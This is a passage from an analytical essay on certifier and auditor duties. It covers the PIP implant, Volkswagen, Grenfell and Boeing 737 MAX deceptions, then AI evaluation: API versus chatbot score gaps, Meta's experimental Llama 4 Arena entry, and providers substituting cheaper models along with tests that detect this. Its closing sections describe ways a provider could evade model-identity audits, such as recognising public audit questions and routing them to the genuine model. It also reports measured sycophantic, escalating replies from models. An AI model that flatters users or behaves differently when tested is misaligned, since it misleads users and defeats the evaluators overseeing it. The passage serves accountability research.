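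In another PIP case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof, 2020) confirmed that patients had no claim under the certifier's contract. It did accept that they could sue in tort if the certifier had broken its duties under the directive, but no claimant seems to have succeeded. TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions in the company's favour, the last in September 2023, and adds that courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain also dismissed claims.

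French and German courts applied the same EU rule, but they seem to have worked from different facts. The German court that referred Schmitt's case recorded that TÜV Rheinland had never inspected PIP's business records. The French courts found that TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked purchase orders and overlooked what they showed. National law and the available evidence also differed, so this may not fully explain the different rulings. But if certifiers are liable only for missing warnings in the records they examine, they can reduce their legal risk by examining fewer records.

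### Watchdogs and bloodhounds

Financial auditors have argued about the same question for much longer. In 1896 the English Court of Appeal decided a case about the Kingston Cotton Mill, whose manager had overstated its stock for years, so the company paid dividends it had not earned. The auditors accepted the manager's signed figures. If they had added the year's purchases to the opening stock and subtracted the sales, they would have seen that the closing stock was implausibly large.

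The court held that the auditors had not been negligent. Lord Justice Lopes said that an auditor "is a watch-dog, but not a bloodhound". In his view, an auditor may believe the company's trusted employees but must thoroughly investigate anything suspicious. This standard is very close to the one in *Schmitt*. The comparison the auditors failed to make was also much like the one the French courts expected of TÜV Rheinland.

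The public has generally expected more of auditors than they undertake to do. Accountants call this difference the expectation gap. Part of it comes from unreasonable expectations, and part from standards that require too little and auditors who don't meet them. PIP's patients were in a similar position. TÜV Rheinland never tested the implants, and the directive did not generally require it to. But the Cour de cassation accepted that the CE mark, which manufacturers put on approved devices, leads users to trust that a product has been through strict controls. It let women outside the EU bring claims on that basis.

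Auditing standards now require much more than the 1896 ruling did. ISA 240, the international standard on fraud, requires professional scepticism: auditors must keep a questioning mind and assess evidence critically, even if they have found the managers honest in the past. In every audit, they must treat managers overriding the company's controls as a risk, test accounting entries for signs of it, and make some procedures unpredictable.

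The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a revised version in July 2025. It applies to audits of accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026, so for most companies with calendar-year accounts, the first audit affected will be the audit of their 2027 accounts. The revision strengthens the requirements on scepticism and sets out more clearly what auditors must do when they suspect fraud. It also requires auditors of listed companies to say more about fraud risks in their reports.

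A duty of scepticism doesn't guarantee that auditors find much fraud. Dyck and colleagues credited auditors with detecting only about a tenth of the frauds that came to light. But most of those cases predate the current standards, and the figure doesn't include frauds that companies didn't attempt because they expected a sceptical auditor.

### The argument for a duty of suspicion

The duty in *Schmitt* begins only when there is evidence against a particular manufacturer. A duty of suspicion would require the certifier to make some checks that do not depend on the manufacturer's honesty, even if nothing seems wrong. It can be defended like this:

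1. A notified body is there to protect people who cannot examine the product themselves.
2. A manufacturer that wants to deceive the certifier prepares the evidence that the certifier normally sees.
3. A certifier that waits for signs of trouble in that evidence will therefore miss the more careful deceptions.
4. Some checks that would expose them cost little compared with the harm they could prevent.
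5. Before the product is on sale, usually nobody else outside the company is in a position to make these checks.
6. A certifier that makes them voluntarily may lose clients to a cheaper and less inquisitive competitor.
7. The law should therefore require every certifier to make some of these checks routinely.

*Schmitt* supports the first premise. PIP is an imperfect example of the second, because its preparations left the NuSil purchases visible, so an alert auditor could have caught the fraud without any new duty. Volkswagen is a better example, because a duty triggered by suspicious results would not have helped until someone tested the cars on the road.

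The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because the cost of checking depends on the product. Comparing the amount of gel a company bought with the number of implants it made is fairly easy, but looking for a hidden function in engine software takes specialists. The argument therefore supports a duty to make a few well-chosen checks, but gives little support to a duty to find every fraud.

EU rules have moved in this direction. *Schmitt* concerned the directive as it stood in PIP's time. CMS reports that in September 2013, partly in response to PIP, the European Commission introduced measures that include unannounced inspections and checks on samples.

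### Cost, search powers, honest firms and liability

Françoise Schlemmer, director of the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, argued in 2015 that an audit of two or three days a year could hardly be expected to detect intentional fraud, Yeo reports. She was probably right about such short audits, but audits can be longer. If the comparison of gel and implants had taken ten extra days a year at €1,500 a day, it would have cost €15,000. That is 13 cents per implant for a company making about 120,000 a year, as PIP apparently did in 2009, and €30 per implant for a company making 500. PIP charged about €100 per implant abroad. A certifier's duty to look for fraud should therefore depend on the manufacturer's size as well as the danger of its products.

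Certifiers also point out that they lack police powers. TÜV Rheinland could not force open a storeroom or compel a chemical distributor to answer questions. But the directive required PIP to authorise all necessary inspections and supply all relevant information. The certifier could also withdraw the certificate, and a manufacturer's refusal to open a storeroom is a reason to do so. The limits of a certifier's powers are a good reason not to hold it responsible for frauds it had no practical means of detecting, but they do not excuse it from using the powers it has.

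Suspicion may also damage cooperation. Certifiers depend on engineers to volunteer awkward facts, and people who feel accused tend to volunteer less. False alarms would also be common. Suppose that 50 of 10,000 manufacturers are cheating, and that comparing each manufacturer's purchases with its output flags 30 of them along with 2 per cent of the honest ones. The certifier then has 229 mismatches, 199 of them innocent. It should therefore ask about a mismatch before imposing any sanction. Checking every company in the same way also helps, because it singles nobody out. Financial auditors routinely ask banks to confirm their clients' balances, so few clients can take this as an accusation.

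Liability is the most serious problem. The fraudulent company is often bankrupt, so the certifier is the defendant with money. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received €16,555, the average of 13 awards made in 2023, the total would be about €223 million, although those awards may not be typical. Schlemmer warned that the cost of insurance against clients' frauds would threaten notified bodies' survival. CMS expected higher prices and slower certification, and thought a fall in the number of notified bodies could create a bottleneck. Patients would also suffer if useful devices reached them late.

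But a duty to check need not come with unlimited liability. The state could enforce it by suspending a certifier's designation, or the law could cap damages for ordinary negligence, as German law does for company auditors. The law could also specify a minimum set of checks and protect a certifier from liability if it carries them out competently. This would remove the incentive to look at less, and insurers could estimate the risk more easily. But manufacturers could also read the list and prepare for it, as Volkswagen did with the published driving cycles. The certifier would therefore have to choose some of the checks itself, and a court would still have to judge afterwards whether it chose reasonably.

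## Which powers and information rights would have exposed each deception

A certifier that can make only a few extra checks needs to know which ones are likely to expose a deception. The four cases help show which, because investigators later found out what each manufacturer had hidden and where the evidence was. A certifier can miss a deception because it has no right to make the necessary check, because it has the right but doesn't use it, or because it checks in the wrong place. TÜV Rheinland had most of the rights it needed at PIP, including the rights to ask for purchase records, test implants and arrive without notice.

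### Purchase records and the missing gel

A mass balance, the comparison of purchases with output that TÜV Rheinland's auditors never made, comes down to a simple sum for each year:

expected closing stock = opening stock + purchases − (units made × material per unit)

If the answer is negative, or far from what is in the storeroom, either the records or the product must be wrong.

The French Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023) reports that PIP's purchases of NuSil gel fell sharply from 2002 and stopped in 2004, when its roughly 20,000 certified implants needed about 6,600 litres. To fill them with NuSil gel, PIP would have had to start the year with at least 33 drums of 200 litres in stock, worth about €231,000 at the price its head of research gave. The auditors who came that November could have looked for the drums in the previous year's stock records.

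Real factories spill gel, reject implants and make them in several sizes, so an auditor has to allow a margin, which is 10 per cent in the table. All the numbers except the PIP figures are invented. The invented factories also make 20,000 implants a year and keep their stock constant.

| Factory | Approved gel bought | Shortfall against 6,600 litres | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP in 2004 | None | 100% | Asks to see the stock |
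| Honest, with some waste | 6,900 litres | None | Nothing |
| Half the implants contain cheap gel | 3,300 litres | 50% | Asks to see the stock |
| One implant in 20 contains cheap gel | 6,270 litres | 5% | Nothing |

The last factory would escape detection, but it would gain little. PIP's own gel was about €30 a litre cheaper than NuSil's, so replacing all 6,600 litres would save about €198,000 a year. A company that kept within the 10 per cent margin could save at most about €19,800. Even a crude mass balance would therefore remove about nine-tenths of the profit from substituting gel.

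A manufacturer could defeat the check by buying the approved gel and throwing it away, or by forging invoices, though PIP did neither. Throwing the gel away would save the manufacturer no money, and an auditor can counter forged invoices by asking the supplier how much it delivered.

Afssaps later recommended that unannounced inspections always include a mass balance. It also wanted inspectors to look at what a company pays for its materials, because a low price can indicate poor quality.

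Purchase records would have revealed little about the other three manufacturers. But a similar calculation might have given certifiers reason to question the larger Audi diesels, which injected urea solution into the exhaust. A certifier could have multiplied the amount of solution a car used per kilometre in the official test by the distance between services, and compared the result with the capacity of its urea tank. If the tank was too small, the car could not have been using urea at that rate on the road.

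### Whether a surprise visit would have found the drums

The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023) records that the Cour d'appel de Paris had no doubt that a surprise visit to PIP from September 2006 onwards would have uncovered the drums and the orders for industrial gel, because employees would not have had time to hide the drums and took no particular care to conceal the orders except during audits. Afssaps, by contrast, saw "no obvious reason" to think that even an unexpected inspection would have worked, because the fraud was so elaborate.

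The court's view has better support. Jean-Claude Mas and his former managers said workers hid the materials after TÜV Rheinland announced a visit. Workers could hardly have moved so much gel while auditors waited at reception. If three-quarters of the roughly 120,000 implants that PIP made in 2009 contained its own gel, the factory used nearly 30,000 litres of it that year, or about three 200-litre drums a week.

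Afssaps' inspections do not support its pessimism either. In March 2010 it gave PIP five days' notice and still found the fraud on the second day, although the inspector knew from a photograph what to look for. Its June 2001 inspection found only NuSil gel, but there may have been no unapproved gel to find. The criminal investigation dated the use of unapproved gel from October 2002, although PIP later said it had already started using it by the time of the 2001 inspection.

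But the Paris judges were probably too certain. TÜV Rheinland argued that a surprise visit is not a search and that auditors may only follow up the problem that prompted it. The known problems concerned sterilisation and complaints, so auditors might have spent the day checking sterilisation. The purchase orders might not have helped them, since the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence found that PIP deleted these orders from its purchasing database. A surprise visit would have been far more reliable if the auditors had done the mass balance beforehand and then asked to see the missing gel.

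### Testing what customers actually receive

Testing implants from hospitals or distributors would have bypassed the factory. If three-quarters of them contained unapproved gel, one chemical analysis of each of three implants chosen at random would have had a 63 in 64 chance of finding it. According to the commercial court in Toulon, TÜV Rheinland never took an implant from the production line to analyse its contents, though the directive allowed it to run tests during unannounced visits.

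The choice of test matters as much as the choice of sample. Testing customers' Volkswagens, for example, would have exposed the deception only if the testers had driven them on the road.

A certifier that bought Arconic's cladding on the market would have had to prepare it before testing. Arconic sold flat sheets, which other firms cut for riveting or folded into hanging trays called cassettes. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) found no evidence that anyone had tested the sheets to British or European fire standards in the form in which they left the factory. Having some sheets folded into cassettes and burning them would have shown how badly the cassettes performed.

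To expose Celotex's deception, the certifier would have had to rebuild the wall as the test report described it, without the extra fire-resistant boards used in the test. Buying the insulation alone would have revealed nothing, because the misleading part of the test was the wall around it. Samples would have been more useful against Kingspan, another insulation maker, which kept citing a 2005 fire test after changing its foam.

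### Code, settings and the supplier's documents

When the EPA certified Volkswagen's cars, it relied on the company's own description of every device that could affect the emission controls. Independent access to the software would probably have exposed the deception. Contag and colleagues obtained hundreds of copies of the software from car tuners and from Volkswagen's portal for repair shops, so an agency with legal powers could have obtained them too.

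The code alone would not have exposed the deception, because each carmaker's numerical settings determined whether the test-recognition function could detect a test. A certifier therefore needs the settings for the car being approved, and preferably the supplier's documents too.

Bosch's documents included tables listing the engine systems that used the "acoustic condition". In versions from 2005 and 2006, these were only fuel injection and fuel pressure, but later versions added the soot filter. An examiner who could not read machine code could still have asked why a function apparently related to noise affected the soot filter.

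A carmaker that expected someone to read its documents would choose less revealing names. Contag and colleagues also point out that an expensive car can contain 100 million lines of code, and that some tricks, such as over-inflating the tyres for a laboratory test, don't involve software. Access to code therefore works best alongside unpredictable road tests, which can show that something is wrong before anyone knows where to look.

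### Failed tests and the building of the specimen

Arconic had promised the British Board of Agrément the information that would have exposed it. On 2 December 2004, a French laboratory tested the company's panels in riveted and cassette form (Tests 5A and 5B in the Grenfell Tower Inquiry). Arconic gave the Board only the riveted result, although its contract required it to supply "all test data", according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24*. Claude Schmidt, who gave evidence for Arconic, denied deliberate concealment and said the Board had never asked about Test 5B in its audits. But he accepted that presenting the riveted test alone could be seen as a misleading half-truth.

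Schmidt's answer shows that a right to information is weak if it relies on the manufacturer to list its own tests. The Board could not ask for Test 5B by name if it didn't know the test existed. It could have required Arconic to let the laboratory send a list of every test the laboratory had run on the product. Both tests took place on the same day, so the list would have shown that a result was missing. A company could still secretly use a second laboratory, unless laboratories had to register tests before starting them.

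With access to every Boeing simulator session, the FAA's training group would have seen that one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a malfunction, but it might still not have learned that MCAS now worked at low speed. A complete record of Volkswagen's official tests would have shown a series of passes.

Watching the test wall being built would have worked best against Celotex. The company tested it at a fire laboratory, where an independent observer could have compared each layer with the drawings and seen the additional boards. At PIP, an observer would have had to arrive unannounced, because workers could otherwise have filled implants with NuSil gel until the visit ended.

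### Engineers, design changes and complaints

The FAA's training group learned about the 737 MAX mainly from Boeing's technical pilots. If it could also have questioned the engineers who designed MCAS, it would probably have learned of the extension, because a senior engineer knew about it and other Boeing staff had told the FAA's flight-test team. Automatically notifying every FAA group working on the aircraft of each flight-control change would have been even better, because nobody would have had to think of the right question.

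A duty to give notice is much less useful against a company that has decided to lie. PIP had to tell TÜV Rheinland before changing a raw material but did not. Volkswagen told regulators about its 2014 software update but described it as an improvement. The duty mostly helps when information gets lost between departments, and it makes a later omission easier to punish.

Conversations with engineers can also fail to expose a deception if managers prepare the answers. Volkswagen's staff met regulators repeatedly and gave the company's account until one employee departed from it in August 2015. TÜV Rheinland said that its audits included questioning employees, and several people at PIP were unhappy about the gel. Private interviews might have let one of them speak up, though people who feared for their jobs might still have stayed silent.

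Complaints would have exposed PIP only late. Health professionals reported 10 ruptures of its silicone implants from 2000 to 2003 and 13 from 2004 to 2006, according to Afssaps. TÜV Rheinland had no legal right to receive these reports. It argued in court that PIP's rupture rate was about 0.04 per cent up to 2007, similar to other makers' rates, so the figures would have reassured it.

PIP's own complaint records were more informative, because PIP itself reported most of the incidents that Afssaps heard about from 2004 to 2006. When the auditors could not check PIP's complaints database, they could have withheld approval until they had seen it.

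Volkswagen's repair records might also have prompted questions in 2012, when exhaust parts began to fail, but they would not have revealed the cause without an explanation from the engineers. For Boeing, the first incident that drew attention to MCAS was a fatal crash.

### Employees who want to report

At each company, some employees knew facts that the certifier needed. In July 2006, Colin Southgate, a British sales representative for Arconic's panels, wrote to senior colleagues about the panels' fire certificates. According to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry, he admitted that the company had given customers certificates for other products to see whether that would satisfy them. If he had had a secure way to warn the Board, it might have learned of the problem well over a year before it issued its certificate in January 2008, though he may not have wanted to use such a channel.

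Tips prompted action at PIP. An anonymous tip in 1996 included documents showing a wrong expiry date and mixed-up implants, and French authorities inspected the company and monitored it into 1997. The photographs of containers in 2009 and 2010 led inspectors to the gel. But someone also has to read and answer the reports. Afssaps, which had left a surgeon's letters unanswered, later recommended that everyone who reports a problem receive a response.

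Legal protection from dismissal would probably have encouraged more people at PIP and Volkswagen to speak up. But they would still have had a reason to stay silent, because exposing the fraud threatened the company and everyone's job with it.

### Rights that nobody enforced

The British Board of Agrément could refuse to renew a certificate, and its policy was to review each one every three years. Its project manager Valentina Amoroso reviewed Arconic's certificate in 2014–15 and 2016–17. Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 28* reports that Arconic ignored her request for the information she needed, including anything that would invalidate the certificate.

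By then Arconic had more recent bad results. In November 2013 tests, the riveted panel was rated class C and the cassette class E, on a European scale that runs from A1, the best, to F. Arconic reclassified both as E in January 2014, but the Board's certificate still relied on an earlier B. The Board spent 16 months trying to get up-to-date data, then used what it found on Arconic's website, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*. Building's *BBA certificate for Grenfell ACM was based off information on supplier's website* reports that Amoroso admitted to the inquiry that she had not seen crucial test data before the renewal.

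Arconic had already sent the certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower in April 2014, so a refusal in 2015 might have come too late for that building, but it could still have warned other buyers.

The Board's income came from manufacturers who had chosen to apply, so it had a reason to avoid confronting them. Building's *Arconic 'threatened' to cut ties with testing house* also reports that the inquiry heard Arconic had threatened to cut ties unless its panels were approved. California's regulator was in a stronger position in 2015 because it did not depend on Volkswagen for business, and Volkswagen could not sell new diesels in the state without its approval. One remedy for a private certifier would be a rule that a certificate lapses automatically if the manufacturer does not supply its test results by a fixed date. The certifier would then not have to decide whether to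 offend a client.

The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) assesses whether certifiers and laboratories are competent. The Independent reported from the inquiry that, from 2005, UKAS repeatedly found problems at the Building Research Establishment (BRE), the laboratory that carried out fire tests for Kingspan. A UKAS director said that a 2021 report seemed to show BRE had not learned from the past. Building's *Review body raised 'serious concerns' about BRE five years before Grenfell fire* describes a similar series of critical reports.

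UKAS relied heavily on the organisations it assessed to be open with it, so it could miss whatever they did not show it. When it did find a problem, it could only suspend or withdraw accreditation. Stopping a major laboratory's work over recurring but moderate faults would have disrupted many innocent customers. A supervisor with only such drastic sanctions will often settle for another promise to improve. Fines, published findings or compulsory extra inspections would give it sanctions it could realistically use.

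### What the law grants now

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, includes several checks that would have exposed PIP. Notified bodies must audit manufacturers at least once a year and visit unannounced at least once every five years. They must test samples from production or the market. For the highest-risk devices, including breast implants, they must also test essential materials and, where appropriate, check that the quantities bought or produced match the number of finished devices (a mass balance). CMS notes that the EU's first response, in 2013, was partly a non-binding recommendation.

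Even at five-year intervals, at least one such visit would have taken place during PIP's fraud. The words "where appropriate" give notified bodies some discretion over the mass balance, so its value depends on how willing they are to perform one.

Since September 2020, EU Regulation 2018/858 has given car approval authorities and their testing services access to any vehicle software and algorithms they consider necessary. Each member state must also test at least one vehicle a year for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before, with a minimum of five. A country with two million new registrations must test 50. That is a small number, but thousands of cars share the same software, so one well-chosen test can expose deception across a whole model. The European Commission can also run tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

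In the United States, the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or airspeed without a command from the pilots. They must describe what the system does and how it can fail, and report later changes that would materially alter their disclosures. These requirements closely fit MCAS. The law also bars manufacturers from restricting direct contact between the FAA and employees who act on its behalf, and extends whistleblower protection to manufacturers' staff.

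A company that knowingly breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing had estimated that simulator training would cost $243.6 million, so this penalty alone would not have deterred it, even if it had been certain to be caught. The FAA must also make sure a disclosure reaches all the staff who need it, which did not happen with the 737 MAX.

British reform is less advanced. The housing ministry's *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) set out the government's proposals in February. According to Mills & Reeve's *Construction products regulatory reforms* (2026), the white paper's foreword promises to bring all construction products under regulation through a general safety requirement, and to penalise testing and certifying bodies that do not act in the public interest. The Fire Protection Association's *Consultation open on Construction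 Products Reform White Paper* (2026) notes that the new system needs primary and secondary legislation.

The UK government has published its response to the consultation on its *Construction Products Reform White Paper*. The housing ministry, MHCLG, aimed to introduce regulations for the general safety requirement by the end of 2026 and bring them into force in late 2027. Penalties could make certifiers more willing to refuse a manufacturer like Arconic, but certifiers will still need a reliable way to learn about tests the manufacturer has not mentioned.

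### Ten rights and four cases

The table gives a judgement on each right as it stood at the time of the deception. "Effective" means that using the right fully would probably have exposed the main deception.

| Right | PIP | Volkswagen | Fire tests | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase and stock records | Available, only partly used; effective | Little use, except perhaps for urea | Little use | No use |
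| Samples from the market | Available, unused; effective with chemical analysis | Effective only with road tests | Effective for Arconic if folded and burned | Little use |
| Source code and settings | Not relevant | Not routinely examined; probably effective | Not relevant | Possible help to design staff |
| Every test run | Possible help | Little use, as official tests were passes | In Arconic's contract, not enforced; effective | Would have shown one pilot's slow reaction |
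| Presence when the specimen is built | Effective only without notice | No use | Effective for Celotex | No use |
| Direct access to engineers | Possible help if private | Worked once, in August 2015 | Possible help | Limited for the training group; probably effective |
| Prior notice of design changes | Required; PIP ignored it | Misleading notice of the 2014 update | Useful for Kingspan's new foam | Incomplete; effective if sent to every group |
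| Complaint and incident data | Incomplete; effective only late | Possible warning from failed parts | Little use | Too late |
| Protected reporting by staff | Probably effective | Probably effective | Possible help | Possible help |
| Power to refuse or withdraw a certificate | Available, unused | Threat of refusal helped in 2015 | Available, unused against Arconic | Available, but the training group lacked the facts |

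## When the AI model tested is not the one people use

An AI developer can change its product for every customer within minutes of a test, without having to hide any physical materials. Checking that the product sold is the one tested is therefore even harder for a chatbot than for a breast implant. Researchers also often test something other than what most people use. They send questions through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software query a model on the company's servers, whereas most people use a website or an app.

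### What a deployed system consists of

A language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the billions of numbers that the developer sets by training. The company that runs the model adds other components, and any of these can differ between the version tested and the version deployed.

| Component | What it does | How the deployed version may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model responds to a text | A later or smaller model, or a copy stored at lower precision to save money |
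| System prompt | Gives the model instructions that users don't see | Present in the app but not in the API |
| Settings | Control randomness and how long the model reasons | Different defaults |
| Filters | Block some requests and answers | Inactive during the test, or changed since |
| Tools | Let the model search the web or run code | Available only in one version |
| Router | Chooses which model answers each request | Sends some users or questions to another model |

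The company can update any of these without changing the product's name. Answers can vary even when nothing is updated, because a server's calculations depend slightly on how many requests it is handling at once. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which a model with its randomness set to zero gave 80 different answers to 1,000 requests.

Some mismatches are deliberate substitution, where a provider charges for one model and answers with a cheaper one. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains that providers have a motive to do this because smaller models cost much less to run and cheats have so far faced little risk of detection. Other mismatches come from undisclosed selection, where a developer tests many versions, or prepares one specially for the test, and publishes the best score without making this clear. The rest are innocent drift, where behaviour changes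 without anyone meaning to mislead. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) discusses such cases, in which the provider believes it has been serving the same model throughout.

### The API and the chat product side by side

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the website. They asked each question five times. To make the comparison fair, they opened a fresh chat for each question, turned off personalisation, and submitted the API and website requests within seconds of each other.

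All seven systems scored higher through the API than on the website, by 3.4 percentage points on average, though some gaps were much larger. On a test of whether a model takes the user's side in a moral dispute regardless of the facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points higher through the API. Rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT 5.3 Instant through the API but lower on the website.

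Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the website's behaviour by adding system prompts that had circulated publicly. This reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Changing the randomness settings made no significant difference to accuracy. The researchers could not confirm that the website and the API used the same weights, so some of the gap may come from the two running different models.

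Testing a model through its API can also make the product look worse than it is. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a second AI model play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas, in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, and research assistants graded the replies. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much flattery, escalation and other harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT. In ChatGPT, it also referred the user to outside help 40 times as often. For GPT-5, the difference was smaller and reversed, with more harmful behaviour in ChatGPT. An auditor who used only the API would have overestimated harmful behaviour in ChatGPT with GPT-4o and underestimated it with GPT-5.

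OpenAI's documentation presented both these API versions as ways to evaluate the chat product. Kirgis and colleagues also found that one API endpoint, the address where software sends requests, reversed its behaviour within two months. The sample was small and the graders agreed only moderately, but so large a change is hard to attribute to grading alone. Both endpoints had "latest" in their names, so users could at least expect updates.

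Some safeguards apply only in the chat product, so a test through the API would miss them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, describes two on Claude.ai in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026): a banner that directs people with questions about voter registration or polling places to a nonpartisan source, and a system prompt included in every conversation.

When the news site Proof News tested models' answers to election questions through their APIs, a Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless", saying that Llama 2 was a model for developers and not one the public would ask about elections. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* points out that companies build apps on these APIs, so voters may receive the same answers without knowing where they came from. The API is therefore also a deployed version, and an auditor has to say which version a result applies to. The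 developer can prevent later disputes about which safeguards were active during a test by recording them.

### The Llama 4 version that Meta entered

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard run by LMArena, ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. In the announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the company's head of generative AI promoted the Maverick model's value for money and cited an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". The version of Maverick that the public could download was not the one that had earned the score.

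LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena also changed its rules and rated the public version, which did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews.

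According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and that the one it entered on the leaderboard was optimised for chat. Meta denied having trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. The leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the entry's name.

This case is milder than PIP's because Meta did not claim that the two versions were identical. But the announcement was close to a half-truth, since it used one version's score to promote another and a reader could easily have missed the significance of "experimental". LMArena could measure the difference because Meta had published the weights. Otherwise, it could have tested only what Meta chose to serve.

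### Twenty-seven private versions

Developers could also test unreleased versions in the Arena under false names and keep the results private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports 10 such versions from Google, 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and none from university laboratories, based on comparisons the researchers collected between January and March 2025. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

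To measure how much luck affects a score, the researchers secretly entered the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. This gap is unremarkable, because a model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52 votes in 100 and each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. But a developer that could publish either score would naturally choose the higher one.

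The advantage grows with the number of entries. If those margins are ordinary 95 per cent intervals, each score has a standard error of about 11 points. The best of 27 identical copies would then score, on average, about two standard errors, or roughly 20 points, above its true level by luck alone. Scores vary more when the versions really differ. Singh and colleagues entered two variants of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. They also simulated the effect, but their paper is inconsistent, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another.

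LMArena replied that it publishes only the score of the model a developer releases, so that developers cannot simply report their highest test score. Willison objected that this missed the main point, since a developer can look at all the scores and then release the highest-scoring variant. According to The Decoder, LMArena also said that it tried to meet every developer's request for testing, and disputed that entering several variants automatically gives an advantage.

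LMArena's rule prevents a developer from advertising one version's score and releasing another, but the winning score still partly reflects luck unless the leaderboard discards the votes from private testing and rates the released model on new ones. Choosing a version that voters really prefer is legitimate product development. But someone who sees one good score and doesn't know about 26 others will overestimate how reliable that score is, just as a certifier would with the hypothetical heater that passed one test in five. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every result permanently and limiting the number of private versions.

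### Identifying a model from its answers

An outsider who can't see a model's weights can still compare its answers with those of known models. Parikh asked 94 models 96 simple questions, such as "Name a smell", repeating each question eight times and requiring one-word answers. Most models give similar answers most of the time, but each has some unusual answers that it gives repeatedly.

Suppose model A answered "petrichor" six times and "lavender" twice, while model B answered "lavender" all eight times. Parikh's method adds 0.1 to each count, so that an answer a model has never given counts as unlikely but not impossible. If an unidentified model answers "petrichor", the odds that it is A rather than B rise by a factor of 6.1 ÷ 0.1, or 61. If it answers "lavender", they fall by a factor of about four. Multiplying these factors across 40 different questions identified the right model among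 the 94 in 92.5 per cent of trials.

In October 2026, Parikh used the method to audit OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies running the same freely available models. The audit cost $7.20, and 92 of 96 endpoints tested matched the model they advertised.

| Advertised model | Closest match in the audit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | Gemma 4 31B | Another company's model |
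| Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2 | Probably the right model with reasoning turned off |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | Mistral Small 2603 | Unresolved; perhaps a newer release |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen 3.8 27B | Unresolved |

There is strong evidence that the endpoint offered as Llama was running Gemma 4. When asked which model it was, it usually output "Gemma 4". Providers bill by the token, a word or piece of a word, and Llama and Gemma divide text differently. For three test messages, this endpoint charged for exactly as many tokens as Gemma 4 does. The provider told Parikh that it was serving Meta's official release but did not address the token counts. By 20 October the endpoint was no longer on OpenRouter. None of this shows whether someone substituted the model on purpose or made a mistake in setting it up.

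Billing records also revealed text that users never saw. A one-line question about the date was billed as 12 tokens on GPT-4o and 1,247 on Grok 4.7, so either the developer or OpenRouter was adding more than a thousand tokens.

OpenRouter may be a relatively honest part of the market. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examines 24 endpoints from "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Endpoints advertised as GPT or DeepSeek models often did not match the advertised model. At two of the services, the supposed GPT-5 resembled the Chinese models GLM-4 or DeepSeek-V3.

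*AgentProv* (2026) describes another approach, Model Equality Testing, which checks whether an endpoint's answers come from the same statistical distribution as a trusted copy's, without trying to identify the model. According to Parikh, 11 of 31 Llama endpoints differed from Meta's weights on this test. But the test also rejected genuine models 67 per cent of the time when the provider had added a system prompt. A difference is therefore a reason to investigate but weak evidence of fraud.

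A careful cheat might substitute a cheaper model in only one request out of ten. The company TokenRhythm Technologies designed a test for this, described in *API-TAIL* (2026):

1. The auditor runs the advertised model and calculates how surprising each of the provider's answers would be if that model had written it.
2. The auditor finds the randomness setting at which the answers as a whole look typical. This allows for honest differences in how providers run the model.
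3. The auditor counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising.
4. If there are more of these than honest configurations normally produce, the provider fails.

With 200 requests, the test wrongly failed each of 26 apparently honest endpoints at most 7 per cent of the time. TokenRhythm simulated cheating by mixing in other models' answers. When one answer in ten came from a substitute, the test detected the cheating at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It never detected the cheating in one set-up, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

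That test requires the weights of the advertised model, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish for their leading models. Parikh's method works without the weights, but its profiles record how each model responds to customers' queries. If a developer had given an auditor one version and the public another from the start, the public version would still match its profile. The auditor would need to profile the version supplied for the audit and compare the deployed version with that profile.

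A provider could also cheat on the identity test. Parikh's questions are public, so the provider could recognise them and send only those to the genuine model. This would closely resemble Volkswagen's switch, and nobody has tested how well secret questions would protect against it.

### Models that recognise a test

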